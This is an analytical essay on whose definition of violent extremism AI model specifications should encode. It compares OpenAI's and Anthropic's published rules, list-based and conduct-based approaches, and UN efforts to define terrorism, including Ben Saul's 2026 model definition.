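# Whose definition of violent extremism should AI model specifications encode?

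## What a rule on violent extremism has to settle

Violent extremism is a policy term for violence in the service of an extreme ideology, and for support of that violence. Governments use it in counter-terrorism work, and social media companies use it in their content rules. AI developers now use it, or similar phrases, to identify requests their models should refuse. The term has no agreed legal definition, so telling a model not to help violent extremists does not tell it who they are, and governments differ widely on who counts as one.

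Developers publish their rules in model specifications, which describe how their AI models should behave, and in usage policies, which set out what people may do with those models and which the companies enforce against users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers the models behind ChatGPT. Anthropic calls the specification for its Claude models a constitution. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company writes mainly for humans, so that employees, users and policymakers can argue over the same text, whereas Askell and Carlsmith wrote *Claude's Constitution* for the model itself. Both companies describe the behaviour they intend and admit that their models sometimes depart from it. A refusal is when a model declines all or part of a request.

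### The basic terms

Terrorism is usually defined as serious violence meant to terrorise the public or coerce a government. Legislators disagree about details, such as whether damage to property is enough.

Violent extremism is a broader term than terrorism because it includes support for violence as well as violence itself. The term may cover someone who runs a propaganda channel for an armed group but commits no violence. The United Nations' Plan of Action to Prevent Violent Extremism leaves member states to define both terms, within the limits of international human rights law. The UN's *Information Note for Media Plan of Action* describes violent extremism as a phenomenon "without clear definition".

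"Extremism" without the word "violent" is even broader, and some laws apply it to ideas or groups that use no violence. Whether a model's rule includes "violent" therefore matters a great deal. Without that word, a model might refuse to help a peaceful religious minority write its newsletter because a government had declared the minority extremist.

Designation is an official or corporate decision to put a group or person on a list of terrorists or extremists. British law calls it proscription, and removal from a list is called delisting. Designation is more precise than the other three terms because each decision has a date and a signatory. But a designation shows only that an authority made a decision. Governments designate groups for diplomatic reasons as well as on evidence of violence, and they also delist them for diplomatic reasons.

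### Who counts, and what the model may still do

Every rule on violent extremism determines, at least implicitly, which groups, causes or acts count as violent extremist and what the model may still do when a request involves them. A user might ask the model to describe a group's history, translate its statements, set out the argument for its cause, praise it, write recruitment material for it or raise money for it. Most people would let the model describe the history but not write recruitment material for a group they agree is terrorist. Most of the disagreement is about the requests in between and about which groups the rule should cover.

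OpenAI's published rule covers in some detail how the model should treat violent extremism. The model may not praise, endorse or aid "extremist agendas that promote violence", but it may discuss them factually or critically. The worked examples that name a group all use ISIS, which hardly any government defends. They help show where description ends and recruitment begins, but they don't help with a group whose status is disputed.

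Hezbollah, a Lebanese movement, has an armed force, members of parliament, and a network of schools and clinics. The United States designated the whole organisation as terrorist in 1997, while the European Union listed only its military wing in 2013. A user might ask a model to write a donation appeal for a clinic that Hezbollah runs in southern Lebanon.

The model's response to this request depends on which definition its rule uses. If the rule copies the American designation, the appeal counts as fundraising for a terrorist organisation, and the model refuses. If it copies the European listing of 2013, the clinic falls outside the listed part of the organisation, and the model can treat the request like any other charity appeal unless something suggests the money will go to the fighters. If the rule names no groups and forbids only help with violence, the answer depends on where the money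 ends up, which the model cannot check.

If the same user had asked what social services Hezbollah provides, a model could have answered under any of the three rules, though it might have introduced the group differently. So scope matters more as treatment gets stricter. A developer needs to know exactly whom its rule covers if it also refuses praise, fundraising or sympathetic argument. It hardly needs a list if it refuses only operational help with violence, because it would refuse that help to anybody.

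### Lists and conduct

A rule on violent extremism can be list-based, applying to whoever is on a named list, or conduct-based, applying to certain acts, such as recruiting for violence, no matter who commits them.

A list is attractive because anyone can check it. Askell and Carlsmith argue that clear rules in general are more transparent and predictable, that violations are easier to spot, and that users find it harder to talk a model out of following them. They also argue that rules often don't cover unforeseen situations and can do damage when followed rigidly. Lists of extremists have these problems in practice. A man who plans an attack alone belongs to no listed group. A new group may kill people for months before any government designates it, and an old one may stay on the list after it has disbanded or won an election. A model that learned the list in training will also keep applying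 the old version after a group is delisted, unless the developer retrains the model or supplies an updated list while it is running.

Conduct-based rules avoid most of this but require more judgment in each case. The drafter has to define both violence and help. A flat ban on recruiting for violence would cover a recruitment poster for a national army. Most people would want an exception for that, but to write one, the drafter would again have to decide which armed organisations are legitimate, including whether a militia that governs territory or a government in exile with a guerrilla force qualifies.

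A developer can also combine the two kinds of rule, forbidding the model to recruit for violence on anyone's behalf and also forbidding it to raise money for groups on a particular list. Whether the model could help with the clinic appeal would depend on the list, but it would refuse to recruit fighters for either Hezbollah or its unlisted rivals.

### From the written rule to the answer

Several steps separate the published rule from a model's answer, and the model does not look up the rule for each question. Wherever the rule is vague, somebody at one of those steps has to decide what it means.

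The developer may begin with more detailed, unpublished guidance. OpenAI states that its public text does not set out every internal policy distinction. Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic may give Claude more specific guidelines, some of which it may use mainly in training "without broad publication". In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the law professor criticises this part of the constitution as very brief and abstract, and complains that it explains little about its own place in training. A developer could keep a list of extremist groups in such guidance, and outsiders could not read it.

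The next stage is training. In a common method, annotators, who may be people or other models, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the developer trains the model to prefer the kind of answer they picked. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) treats each choice as an act of interpretation, because the annotator has to read the request, match it to principles that may be vague or in conflict, and decide which principle takes priority.

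An annotator comparing a refusal of the clinic appeal with a draft of it would have to do what *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* describes, and would probably fall back on their existing view of Hezbollah. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares this discretion to that of judges. Precedents and hierarchies of norms limit the discretion of courts, while annotators and developers have few such constraints and are "essentially designing their 'legal system'".

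Newer methods train the model on the text of the rule. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a procedure in which engineers give a model the relevant policy along with a request, then collect its reasoning and answer. They remove the policy and train the model on the request, reasoning and answer, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. Another model with access to the policy then scores new answers, and those scores guide further training. Anthropic also uses its constitution directly to produce synthetic training data and rank responses, according to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). These methods remove some guesswork about what the rule is, but they cannot supply a definition that the drafters left out.

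There is some evidence that AI models interpret the same rules differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and put them to twelve models. They then gave three AI judges the whole OpenAI specification and asked whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. The three together scored 0.42 on a standard measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and much of the disagreement came from different readings of the specification's wording. All five models broke the specification in 9.7% of the cases where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% where they differed least. The requests were general dilemmas and the models are now old, so the figures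 do not carry over to armed groups, but "extremist" is hardly more precise than the words the judges disagreed about. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly reports that different models interpret the same rules differently when they have no guidance on interpretation.

Developers then add classifiers, separate models that sort requests or answers into permitted and forbidden kinds. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and never receives the written policy. If the labellers marked every friendly mention of Hezbollah as extremist, the classifier will block such mentions, whatever policy the company has published. Newer classifiers take the policy as an input, so a developer can change a definition without retraining. However, OpenAI has found that classifiers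 trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says that a classifier can trigger extra instructions to Claude during a conversation or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer.

The last step concerns the user's account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag conversations and trained staff who review them in context. The staff can ban a user, who may appeal, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. At this step, a loose definition can harm someone more than an unhelpful answer would.

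### What the law requires and what the developer chooses

The law requires developers to refuse some requests. American criminal law forbids material support, meaning money, services, training or other help given to terrorists or designated groups, and it binds OpenAI and Anthropic as American companies wherever their users live. It does not require them to refuse requests for a history of a designated group, or for help with an independent writer's essay in favour of delisting it. A developer that refuses those requests is making its own choice and should be ready to defend it. Other countries have different laws, and some punish expressions of support.

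OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban the use of its services for "terrorism or violence" without defining terrorism, and warn users that the company's rules are no substitute for legal requirements. OpenAI's specification distinguishes more carefully between legal requirements and the company's own choices. The model should operate within applicable law, including local law, consistent with the company's red lines on human rights and safety. If the law requires the model to omit something the specification would otherwise allow, the model must tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

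That duty to notify users covers only omissions that go beyond OpenAI's own limits. When the model refuses under the company's extremism rule, it does not have to notify the user, even if a law would have required the same refusal. A user whose clinic appeal the model turns down may therefore never learn whether to complain to a legislature or to OpenAI.

### One model, many countries

A national regulator works within one legal system. In a democracy, parliament defines violent extremism, a minister signs the list of banned groups, courts can remove an entry, and the people bound by these rules can vote the government out. The regulator's mistakes mostly affect people in its own country. An AI developer has no parliament to supply a definition, and the same model answers users in Lebanon, Germany and the United States.

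OpenAI has largely ruled out varying the rule by country in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Except for legal compliance, localisation may not override anything above the specification's lowest level of authority, and the extremism rule is at the highest. So the company needs one meaning of "extremist" for the whole world, with exceptions where local law requires them.

Location would be an awkward guide in any case. A Lebanese student in Berlin might use an app built by a Texas firm to write about a clinic in Tyre. OpenAI accepts that the jurisdictions of both the developer and the user can matter, which here gives two answers, one American and one German, without considering Lebanon's. The model may not know where the student is, because, as OpenAI acknowledges, a model rarely knows a user's full situation and has only the current interaction to go on.

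Using one government's list everywhere would be simpler to operate, but it would apply that government's foreign policy to people it does not represent, including some who live under a listed group or vote for it. The government may also be at war with a listed group while people on both sides use the same model.

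## What AI developers' published rules say

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules both forbid help with violent extremism, but neither company's rule defines the term or names a list of groups. Readers have to infer how a model should treat Hezbollah from the verbs, examples and exceptions, and the two companies' texts can lead to different answers.

### OpenAI's rule and its examples

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 bans content that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence." The ban has root authority, the highest level in the document, so neither developers who build on the model nor users can switch it off. The spec allows factual or critical discussion in contexts such as news reporting, historical analysis and education.

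OpenAI defines none of these words. "Aids" is the broadest of the three verbs, since a translation or a donation appeal can help a cause without praising it. All three verbs apply to an agenda rather than a group, so a model could read the rule as covering everything a movement like Hezbollah does or only its armed campaign.

"Extremist" is even harder to interpret. If it covered every agenda that promotes violence, the model could not write a speech in favour of a military intervention by an elected government, and OpenAI presumably does not intend that restriction. The word must therefore exclude some violent agendas, but OpenAI doesn't explain which.

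The rule comes with four worked examples, three of them about ISIS. In the simplest, a user asks the model to describe the group. The approved answer describes ISIS as a designated terrorist organisation, traces it to al-Qaeda in Iraq and mentions its mass killings and executions. OpenAI calls the answer "factual and discouraging", although the user had shown no interest in joining.

Another user asks for a pamphlet to convince young people to join ISIS. The model should refuse, then offer to explain how such pamphlets work, list warning signs of radicalisation and suggest how schools and families can counter the propaganda. OpenAI also gives an example of a bad answer, in which the model condemns ISIS and then writes the pamphlet anyway, and notes that a disclaimer does not make the content acceptable. The offer of alternatives reflects a general change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release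 Notes*, the company moved in September 2025 from plain refusals to what it calls safe completion, in which the model gives whatever safe help it can.

The remaining ISIS example reveals the most about definitions. A user writes that they have been considering joining because the group claims to defend traditions. The approved reply says that the United States, the United Nations and the European Union have designated ISIS as a terrorist organisation, warns that supporting such groups is illegal in many places, and suggests talking to someone they trust or seeking mental health support. The reply that OpenAI rejects describes the usual stages of joining, from radicalisation to travel.

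The rule contains no list of its own, but the model uses other people's lists as a reason. This works well for ISIS, because the three authorities agree. For Hezbollah, the American and European listings differ, and OpenAI gives no guidance on whether one government's decision is enough. In the same part of the Spec, OpenAI tells the model to present such ideologies, where relevant, as "harmful and widely discredited" when a user seems vulnerable to radicalisation. That is a fair description for ISIS but an odd one for Hezbollah, which has members of parliament as well as a militia.

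In the last example, which names no group, a user asks for extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, with an explanation of why it is harmful. The model may quote a line from a 1930s antisemitic leaflet if it marks the quotation as propaganda and explains what is wrong with it. Quoting it without that framing breaks the rule.

The pamphlet example is less informative than it looks, because another root rule probably forbids the pamphlet too. That rule bars the model from writing content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular demographic group. In one of OpenAI's examples for the rule, the model refuses to write posts that stir anti-government feeling among 18-to-25-year-olds in Great Britain. A leaflet that played on young people's fears to win them over to a lawful party might also break this rule.

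### The argument for Stalin

The Spec's one example about a named "violent extremist" appears under a different rule, in a section on presenting views from any point of the opinion spectrum. In the example, which OpenAI titles "Asked to argue in favor of a violent extremist", a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. Here OpenAI wants the model to help, and it marks a refusal as a violation. The approved answer notes that Stalin's regime caused millions of deaths, says that his leadership could be seen as effective though not necessarily morally good, and then makes the case, starting with industrialisation.

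Stalin ran a state, so in OpenAI's usage a head of government can be a violent extremist. A list limited to armed groups outside government would omit such leaders. The label alone also does not lead to a refusal.

It is less clear how the example fits with the ban on praise. Its section has only user-level authority, so the extremism rule would override it if the two conflicted. One possible reading is that an argument written on request, with the deaths acknowledged, counts as discussion and not praise. Another is that the essay does little harm because Stalin is dead and his agenda has few recruits. OpenAI does not choose between these readings, and they give different results for an active movement. If a student asks for the best argument that Hezbollah has been good for southern Lebanon, the model can write it with suitable context under the first reading, but may refuse under the second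 because Hezbollah still recruits.

Other parts of the Spec support the first reading. OpenAI tells the model that no topic is off limits, arguing that refusing to discuss a polarising subject is itself a kind of agenda and implicitly supports the prevailing account. But this instruction has the lowest authority in the document and applies only within the content restrictions, so it cannot determine what those restrictions cover.

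### Translating, editing and asking about intent

OpenAI makes one large exception to the extremism rule. The model may transform extremist material that the user supplies, because OpenAI classes it as "sensitive content", along with gore and hateful speech. Permitted tasks include translating, summarising, classifying and correcting grammar. For example, a researcher can paste in a militia's statement and ask for an English translation, or a content moderator can have the model sort a hundred such statements.

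OpenAI reasons that a person who already has a text gains little that is dangerous from a translation, which many simpler tools could produce. The model may not add new forbidden material, fill in missing passages or fetch a text from a title or web address. This exception is sensible for most purposes, and it makes the question of who counts as an extremist less pressing, since the model helps with translation either way.

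The rule is weaker in borderline cases. A recruiter could ask the model to correct the grammar in a clumsy pamphlet he had written, which would improve the propaganda without adding to it. A separate root rule forbids helping users who indicate an illicit purpose, which would rule out helping a recruiter who admitted to being one. When the purpose is unclear and nothing else forbids the answer, the model should usually assume good intentions. It should never ask about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse.

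That last instruction affects how the model handles the fundraising appeal for a Hezbollah clinic. A cautious human copywriter would ask who controls the bank account. The model should not ask that to test the user's motives, so it has to decide from the information it has, which may be one line. The decision then depends on whether raising money for a clinic "aids" an extremist agenda, which the Spec does not resolve.

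### The clause on local law

A country's extremism law may require the model to leave out things that OpenAI would allow. OpenAI covers this in a clause headed "Comply with applicable laws". The clause has system authority, one level below root, so OpenAI can adjust it through its own system messages but outside developers and users cannot.

Suppose a country has banned a peaceful religious minority as extremist and requires AI services to withhold its teachings. A user of the model version deployed there asks what the minority believes. OpenAI's extremism rule does not apply, because the minority promotes no violence. If the model leaves out the teachings to comply with the law, it must notify the user of the omission and the reason in every reply the law affects, without revealing the missing content. It must also identify anything the law requires it to insert, such as a statement that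 the minority is a banned organisation.

The notice is valuable because it separates the government's definition of extremism from the developer's. Users who read that the law required something to be left out can look for it elsewhere, whereas without the notice they could mistake the answer for a complete one. Some governments may object to the notice itself, and OpenAI does not explain what it would do if a law banned such notices.

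Under the clause, the model should follow local law only where this is consistent with OpenAI's red-line principles, which state that its models should never facilitate persecution, mass surveillance or terrorism, among other harms. To uphold these principles, the model may still provide safety-critical information, add context or refuse a request. Helping a ministry list the minority's members would presumably violate them. Withholding the minority's teachings might count as persecution or as ordinary legal compliance, and OpenAI gives no example that shows how to distinguish the two. OpenAI promises further transparency about legal adaptations in its own consumer products, and encourages but does not require the same from companies that build on its models.

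### Changes to the Spec since October 2025

OpenAI has revised the document several times since then. Its notes on the December 2025 revision describe new principles for users under 18. Its notes on the 18 August 2026 revision cover teenagers, questions that rest on false or unsupported premises, and a new section on being clear about the model's abilities. Neither set of notes mentions extremism, but the guidance on premises could still affect answers to questions about armed groups, because those questions often contain a disputed claim.

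The revision of 29 October 2026 was larger. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company reorganised the text around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, so that models can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A request about a group whose status governments dispute is one such situation.

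The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found many line edits but considers the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice, with the red-line principles unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. The wording of the extremism rule may therefore have changed since October 2025, though a change of substance seems unlikely.

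OpenAI now explains the purpose of root rules with less emphasis on physical harm and more on privacy and violations of applicable law. This could affect how models apply the extremism rule, which was a root rule in 2025. If a model interprets root rules as mainly about legality rather than harm, it has more reason to consider who has banned a group, and not just what the group does. This is an inference from a change of emphasis, and OpenAI may not have intended it.

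Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. The same is true of the older examples about ISIS.

### Anthropic's ban on promotion and material support

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets rules for users rather than the model. Users may not use Claude to "incite, facilitate, or promote violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior", or to provide material support for organisations or individuals associated with any of the three. It also forbids them to facilitate or promote any act of violence or intimidation against people, groups, animals or property. Anthropic can warn, limit or suspend users who break the policy. The company says its automatic safeguards may block an answer even when the user has broken no rule.

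Anthropic's policy doesn't define violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour. The same policy defines a minor as anyone under 18, "regardless of jurisdiction", even though national laws differ on the age of majority. No comparable number exists for extremism, but the age rule shows that a company can adopt its own definition where it considers the matter important enough.

Earlier versions of the policy barred users from depicting "support for" the same organisations and individuals, a rule that the ban on material support replaced. Taken literally, the old rule covered a novelist's scene of villagers cheering a militia or a screenwriter's reconstruction of a 1930s rally. It also came close to covering an essay arguing for taking a group off a terrorist list. The present wording permits all of these, provided they don't promote the violence.

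Anthropic's clause forbids practical help. Anthropic does not state that it is using "material support" in the American legal sense, and its clause is wider in one respect. The American ban on supporting particular groups applies only to those that have been officially designated, while Anthropic's clause covers any group or person "associated with" violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour. Someone who asked Claude to build a donations page for an organisation known for racist speech could break the policy even if the organisation had never used violence and no government had listed it.

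The clinic appeal shows how far the two companies' wordings can diverge. Under Anthropic's policy, raising money is a standard form of material support, and the clinic belongs to a movement that many governments associate with terrorism. Using the money for medicine would not exempt the appeal, because the clause concerns who receives the money rather than how it is used. Under OpenAI's rule, a model could reasonably conclude that a clinic is not part of an agenda that promotes violence, and write the appeal. American law may still prevent OpenAI from allowing that, but this would be a separate reason from its extremism rule.

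OpenAI's rule, however, mentions praise and endorsement, while Anthropic's current policy mentions neither. A private eulogy for a dead fighter would therefore break Anthropic's policy only if writing it amounts to promotion. Anthropic's old ban on depicting support would have applied more easily to such a eulogy.

OpenAI's extremism rule includes an allowance for news, history and education. Anthropic's section on violence has no such allowance, although its section on surveillance has one for journalism. A history essay is probably allowed under both companies' rules, since describing a group does not incite, facilitate or promote anything. A sympathetic documentary script is less certain to be allowed.

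### Governments as users

As written, the clause on acts of violence applies to everybody, including armies and police, so a defence ministry's recruitment campaign that celebrated a bombing raid would fall under it as much as a guerrilla's would. But Anthropic reserves the right to agree different terms with certain governmental customers, adapted to their public mission and legal authority, if it judges the safeguards adequate. An insurgent movement can't negotiate such an exception, even if most of the world regards it as legitimate. This difference, set out in a provision about contracts where few people would look for it, is one answer to the question of whose violence counts as extremist.

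The policy also prohibits using Claude to identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organisation. A ministry that considers the religious minority's newsletter extremist could not use Claude to find copies of it for removal, although ordinary content moderation is still allowed.

The minority itself is less well protected. Anthropic's usage policy forbids users to violate any applicable law in their jurisdiction, with no exception for laws that punish peaceful belief. A member who uses Claude to write the newsletter where it is illegal therefore breaks the policy. Claude may still write it, since the clause binds the user and does not instruct the model, but the member could lose the account. The policy has no equivalent to OpenAI's red-line limit on obeying local law, or to its duty to tell users when a law has changed an answer.

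### What to call a disputed group

A model that agrees to discuss a group must still decide whether to describe it with a highly loaded word like "terrorist". By default, OpenAI wants the model to avoid subjective terms on sensitive topics unless it is quoting directly or citing a specific source. Claude's constitution similarly asks for neutral rather than loaded terminology on contested political questions.

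Both instructions point towards attribution. The model can report that the United States has designated Hezbollah as a terrorist group, rather than calling it one itself. The approved answers about ISIS partly do this by referring to designation. Attribution lets the model give accurate information without adopting any government's view, and users in Beirut and Washington can get the same sentence.

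Even when a model attributes each designation to the government that made it, it still has to select which designations to mention, and that choice can suggest a verdict. An answer that cites only the US designation will read differently from one that also lists the governments that have declined to adopt it. OpenAI also wants the model not to be neutral about fundamental human rights violations, and to state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. This is easy with ISIS, whose killings few people defend, but in a civil war where each side accuses the other of massacres, the model would first have to determine which accusations are true.

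Attribution also doesn't help when a user wants more than a description. A model can describe a disputed group entirely in other people's words, but if someone asks it to write the group's fundraising letter, it has to either write it or decline.

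## The United Nations: no agreed definition, and a proposed one

UN member states have never agreed on a definition of terrorism or violent extremism, although UN bodies have written a great deal about both. A developer that does not want to use a US or EU definition might still turn to the UN, since nearly all its users live in member states. The developer could copy one of two UN texts. The first is the Security Council's list of people and groups linked to ISIS (which the UN calls ISIL) and al-Qaida, which every member state must enforce. The second is a non-binding model definition of terrorism that a UN expert, Ben Saul, proposed in January 2026.

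### How "violent extremism" became a UN term

Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, traced the history of the phrase "violent extremism" in the UN Human Rights Council's *Human rights impact of policies and practices* (2020). The Council appoints special rapporteurs as independent experts, and their reports do not bind governments. The idea comes partly from the "exit programmes" of the 1990s in Germany, Norway and Sweden, which tackled growing far-right groups. From the mid-2000s the United States promoted this language abroad, as part of an effort to add persuasion to military force.

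According to Ní Aoláin, the UN first used the words "violent" and "extremism" in the same sentence in 2010, in Security Council resolution 1963. The phrase "countering violent extremism" followed in resolution 2178, which the Council passed in 2014 while thousands of foreigners were travelling to join ISIS. The Secretary-General's 2015 Plan of Action introduced "preventing violent extremism" and made it a priority for UN agencies. The UN had still not defined the term, as the Secretary-General acknowledged in the Plan.

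He did describe violent extremist ideologies as usually promoting intolerance of other religious, cultural and social views. A model that used this as a test would wrongly flag many lawful parties and churches, because such intolerance is common and mostly legal. The General Assembly has since referred to preventing violent extremism "as and when conducive to terrorism", which is narrower but depends on what terrorism means.

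Ní Aoláin considered "violent extremism" significantly more hazardous for human rights than "terrorism", itself a vague term. She criticized laws that drop the word "violent" even more harshly, arguing that they encourage officials to make illegitimate judgments about what is extreme and that non-violent groups end up on official lists. She gave climate activists as an example, citing a *Guardian* report that British counter-terrorism police had listed Extinction Rebellion as an extremist ideology.

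Her legal argument rests on the principle of legal certainty, which requires a criminal law to be precise enough for people to know in advance what it forbids. "Extremism" has no standing in binding international law, so courts have no shared meaning to apply. She concluded that using the word as a criminal category is in itself incompatible with certain fundamental rights.

A rule for single refusals can tolerate some vagueness because a refusal is less serious than a conviction, and the user can still rephrase the request or write the text without help. This argument is weaker when the company bans the user's account or contacts the police. Ní Aoláin also pointed out that people can apply a term unequally when its meaning depends on context, which is as true of annotators as of police officers.

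She noted that governments report their "terrorism and extremism" charges to international bodies as proof of good practice, and earn credit for high numbers even when the people charged are activists. This matters to anyone who might use prosecutions as evidence of who is an extremist.

### Why terrorism has no agreed definition either

The League of Nations made the first attempt to define terrorism. Its 1937 convention defined it as criminal acts against a state intended to create a state of terror, but only British India ratified the convention, as Castillo recounts in *Defining terrorism* (2026), a guide for the Inter-Parliamentary Union. The lack of a definition caused no great legal problem until after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Security Council resolution 1373 ordered every state to make terrorist acts serious crimes. The Council did not define those acts, so each government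 used its own definition.

In October 2004, a month after the school siege in Beslan, Russia, the Council came closer in resolution 1566. It described criminal acts, including against civilians, that have all of the following features:

- The perpetrator intends to cause death or serious bodily injury, or takes hostages.
- The purpose is to provoke a state of terror, intimidate a population, or compel a government or international organisation to do something or refrain from it.
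- The act is already an offence under the international conventions on terrorism.

The Council added that no political, ideological, religious or similar consideration can justify such acts. Lawyers often treat this passage as a working definition, though the Council did not call it one or require states to adopt it. The passage covers only acts that are offences under the international terrorism conventions. Most of these conventions deal with a particular method or target, such as hijacking or attacks on diplomats, and together they leave gaps.

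A comprehensive convention would fill those gaps. India proposed one in 1996, but talks have mostly been stuck since. Prokerala's *UNGA again urges adoption of terrorism convention proposed by India*, a story from an Indian news agency, blames the deadlock on Pakistan and other countries that present some terrorists as "freedom fighters". Those countries see the issue as self-determination for peoples under occupation.

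The dispute over the draft is mostly about exemptions. One proposed text exempts the activities of "armed forces" during an armed conflict, because the laws of war already cover them. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), a bloc of 57 states, wanted to exempt "the parties" to a conflict, including in situations of foreign occupation, which would more clearly cover a guerrilla movement. Negotiators also disagreed about whether to exempt a state's military whenever other international law governs its conduct, or only when it complies with that law. Anyone writing a model specification faces the same two problems if the rule has to make an exception for armies.

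On 1 July 2026 the General Assembly adopted the ninth review of its Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy, which made little progress towards an agreed definition. The vote, requested by the United States, was 140 to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*. The resolution again urges states to make every effort to conclude the convention. Saul notes in ICCT's *A House Divided* that all earlier reviews passed by consensus and that this one was only a technical rollover of the 2023 text. *What's Next After UN Counterterrorism Review Failed to Deliver Reform* (Kimari, Alexion and Homstad, 2026) also found that the review left human rights protections weak. The next review is due in 2029, and an agreed UN definition that developers could use is probably years away.

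### Saul's model definition

Saul, a professor of international law at the University of Sydney, has been Special Rapporteur since late 2023. His January 2026 report to the Human Rights Council updates a model definition that an earlier rapporteur, Martin Scheinin, published in 2010. Alkarama, a human rights group that works on the Arab world, was among those who asked him to revise it.

*Human Rights Council* (2026), Tlhacoane's statement for the Amman Center for Human Rights Studies, reproduces the new definition. It first requires that a terrorist intentionally cause death, serious bodily injury or hostage-taking through a serious criminal act. Shouting at a minister or blocking a motorway therefore falls outside the definition, whatever the motive.

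The purpose must be to terrorise the public or some group within it, or to "unduly compel" a government or international organisation. This follows resolution 1566 closely, apart from "unduly", which is presumably there because people also put pressure on governments in ordinary politics.

Saul also requires a substantial political or ideological purpose, which neither resolution 1566 nor the 2010 model required. This requirement separates terrorism from organised crime. A drug cartel that murders a judge to protect its business may terrify the public and compel the government, but it has no political programme. Saul has urged states to keep organised crime out of their terrorism laws. In Baro's interview with him, *We must ensure human rights are mainstreamed throughout all counter-terrorism programming* (2026), he compared American missile strikes on boats at sea to killing an alleged drug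 dealer on the streets of Washington.

Tlhacoane's version also requires that the conduct "intentionally causes serious damage to a country or an international organization". Read literally, this would exclude many attacks that are widely called terrorism, since a man who stabs two people at a bus stop for a political cause does not seriously damage a country. The European Union's definition has a similar condition but requires only that the act may cause such damage. *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights* (Fuhrer, 2026) summarises the same report without mentioning the condition. A developer should check this clause against the UN document before copying it.

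### Religion, property and mental harm

Many national laws refer to political, religious or ideological causes. According to Fuhrer, Saul leaves out religion because he thinks targeting religious motives often discriminates against and stigmatises believers, and that this harm outweighs the value of condemning them in law. The omission probably excludes few attackers from the definition. ISIS wanted to govern territory, which is a political purpose whatever its theology, and "ideological" would cover many other religiously motivated attacks.

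Castillo made the opposite choice and included religious purposes in her definition for the parliamentary guide, although Saul advised on the guide. Her definition also covers credible threats of violence. The victims must be civilians or other non-combatants, whereas Saul's definition does not limit who they may be.

Saul also leaves out damage to property unless it is a direct means of causing death or injury. Derailing a passenger train would therefore count as terrorism, while burning an empty depot at night would still be a crime but not terrorism, a label Saul wants to reserve for the gravest offences. He leaves out mental harm to avoid expanding liability too far.

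The hardest cases for this approach involve infrastructure. Cutting off a city's electricity in winter may kill people without an explosion. When Ukraine's delegate raised Russian attacks on civilian infrastructure, Saul replied that targeting it to spread terror is a war crime and could, under certain conditions, also be terrorism. A model would need the same flexibility with a request about a power station, because damage to the station may matter much less than harm to the people it supplies.

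### The exclusions

Saul lists several things that are not terrorist offences. In Tlhacoane's text these include advocacy, protest, dissent and industrial action, unless they intentionally cause death or serious bodily injury. That exception does not cover hostage-taking, so strikers who lock a manager in an office overnight would apparently be exempt. The work of impartial humanitarian organisations is also excluded when it follows the laws of war.

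Saul's definition excludes conduct in an armed conflict that does not violate international humanitarian law, so a guerrilla who ambushes an army patrol in a war is not a terrorist. It also excludes the official activities of state military forces, but only as far as they comply with international law, so soldiers who massacre villagers to frighten a region into submission could be terrorists. On both points, Saul's wording is closer to the OIC's position in the convention talks than to its opponents' position.

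The last exclusion is the broadest, covering any act meant to bring about or restore democracy, constitutional rule or the rule of law, and any act meant to defend human rights or put them into practice. Saul presumably has resistance to dictatorship in mind, but the wording Tlhacoane gives does not limit the means. Almost every armed movement says it is fighting for its people's rights. A user could cite this clause when asking a model for a leaflet recruiting bombers to attack a dictator's supporters in a crowded market. A developer would have to add that the exclusion never covers deliberate attacks on civilians.

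Saul originally asked for submissions on three terms, including "terrorist organisation" and "violent extremism", according to ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which sent him a submission. He had already urged regional organisations to amend vague definitions of both terrorism and violent extremism in a statement from UN Human Rights Special Procedures (2024). However, neither Tlhacoane nor Fuhrer mentions that the 2026 report includes a model definition of "terrorist organisation" or "violent extremism".

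Saul's text defines an offence, so a developer could use it to decide whether a bombing was terrorism, but not how many bombings make a party that runs schools and clinics a terrorist organisation. It also can't serve as the definition of "violent extremism" in an existing rule. The developer would have to replace that term with "terrorism" and decide separately how to treat propaganda and praise.

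### The debate in March 2026

Saul presented the report to the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 10 and 11 March, and many speakers welcomed it. Mayssa Achek, speaking for the Cairo Institute for Human Rights Studies, called the definition exemplary and described systematic misuse of counter-terrorism across the Arab region (*Vague definitions of terrorism used to suppress peaceful opposition and undermine rights*, 2026).

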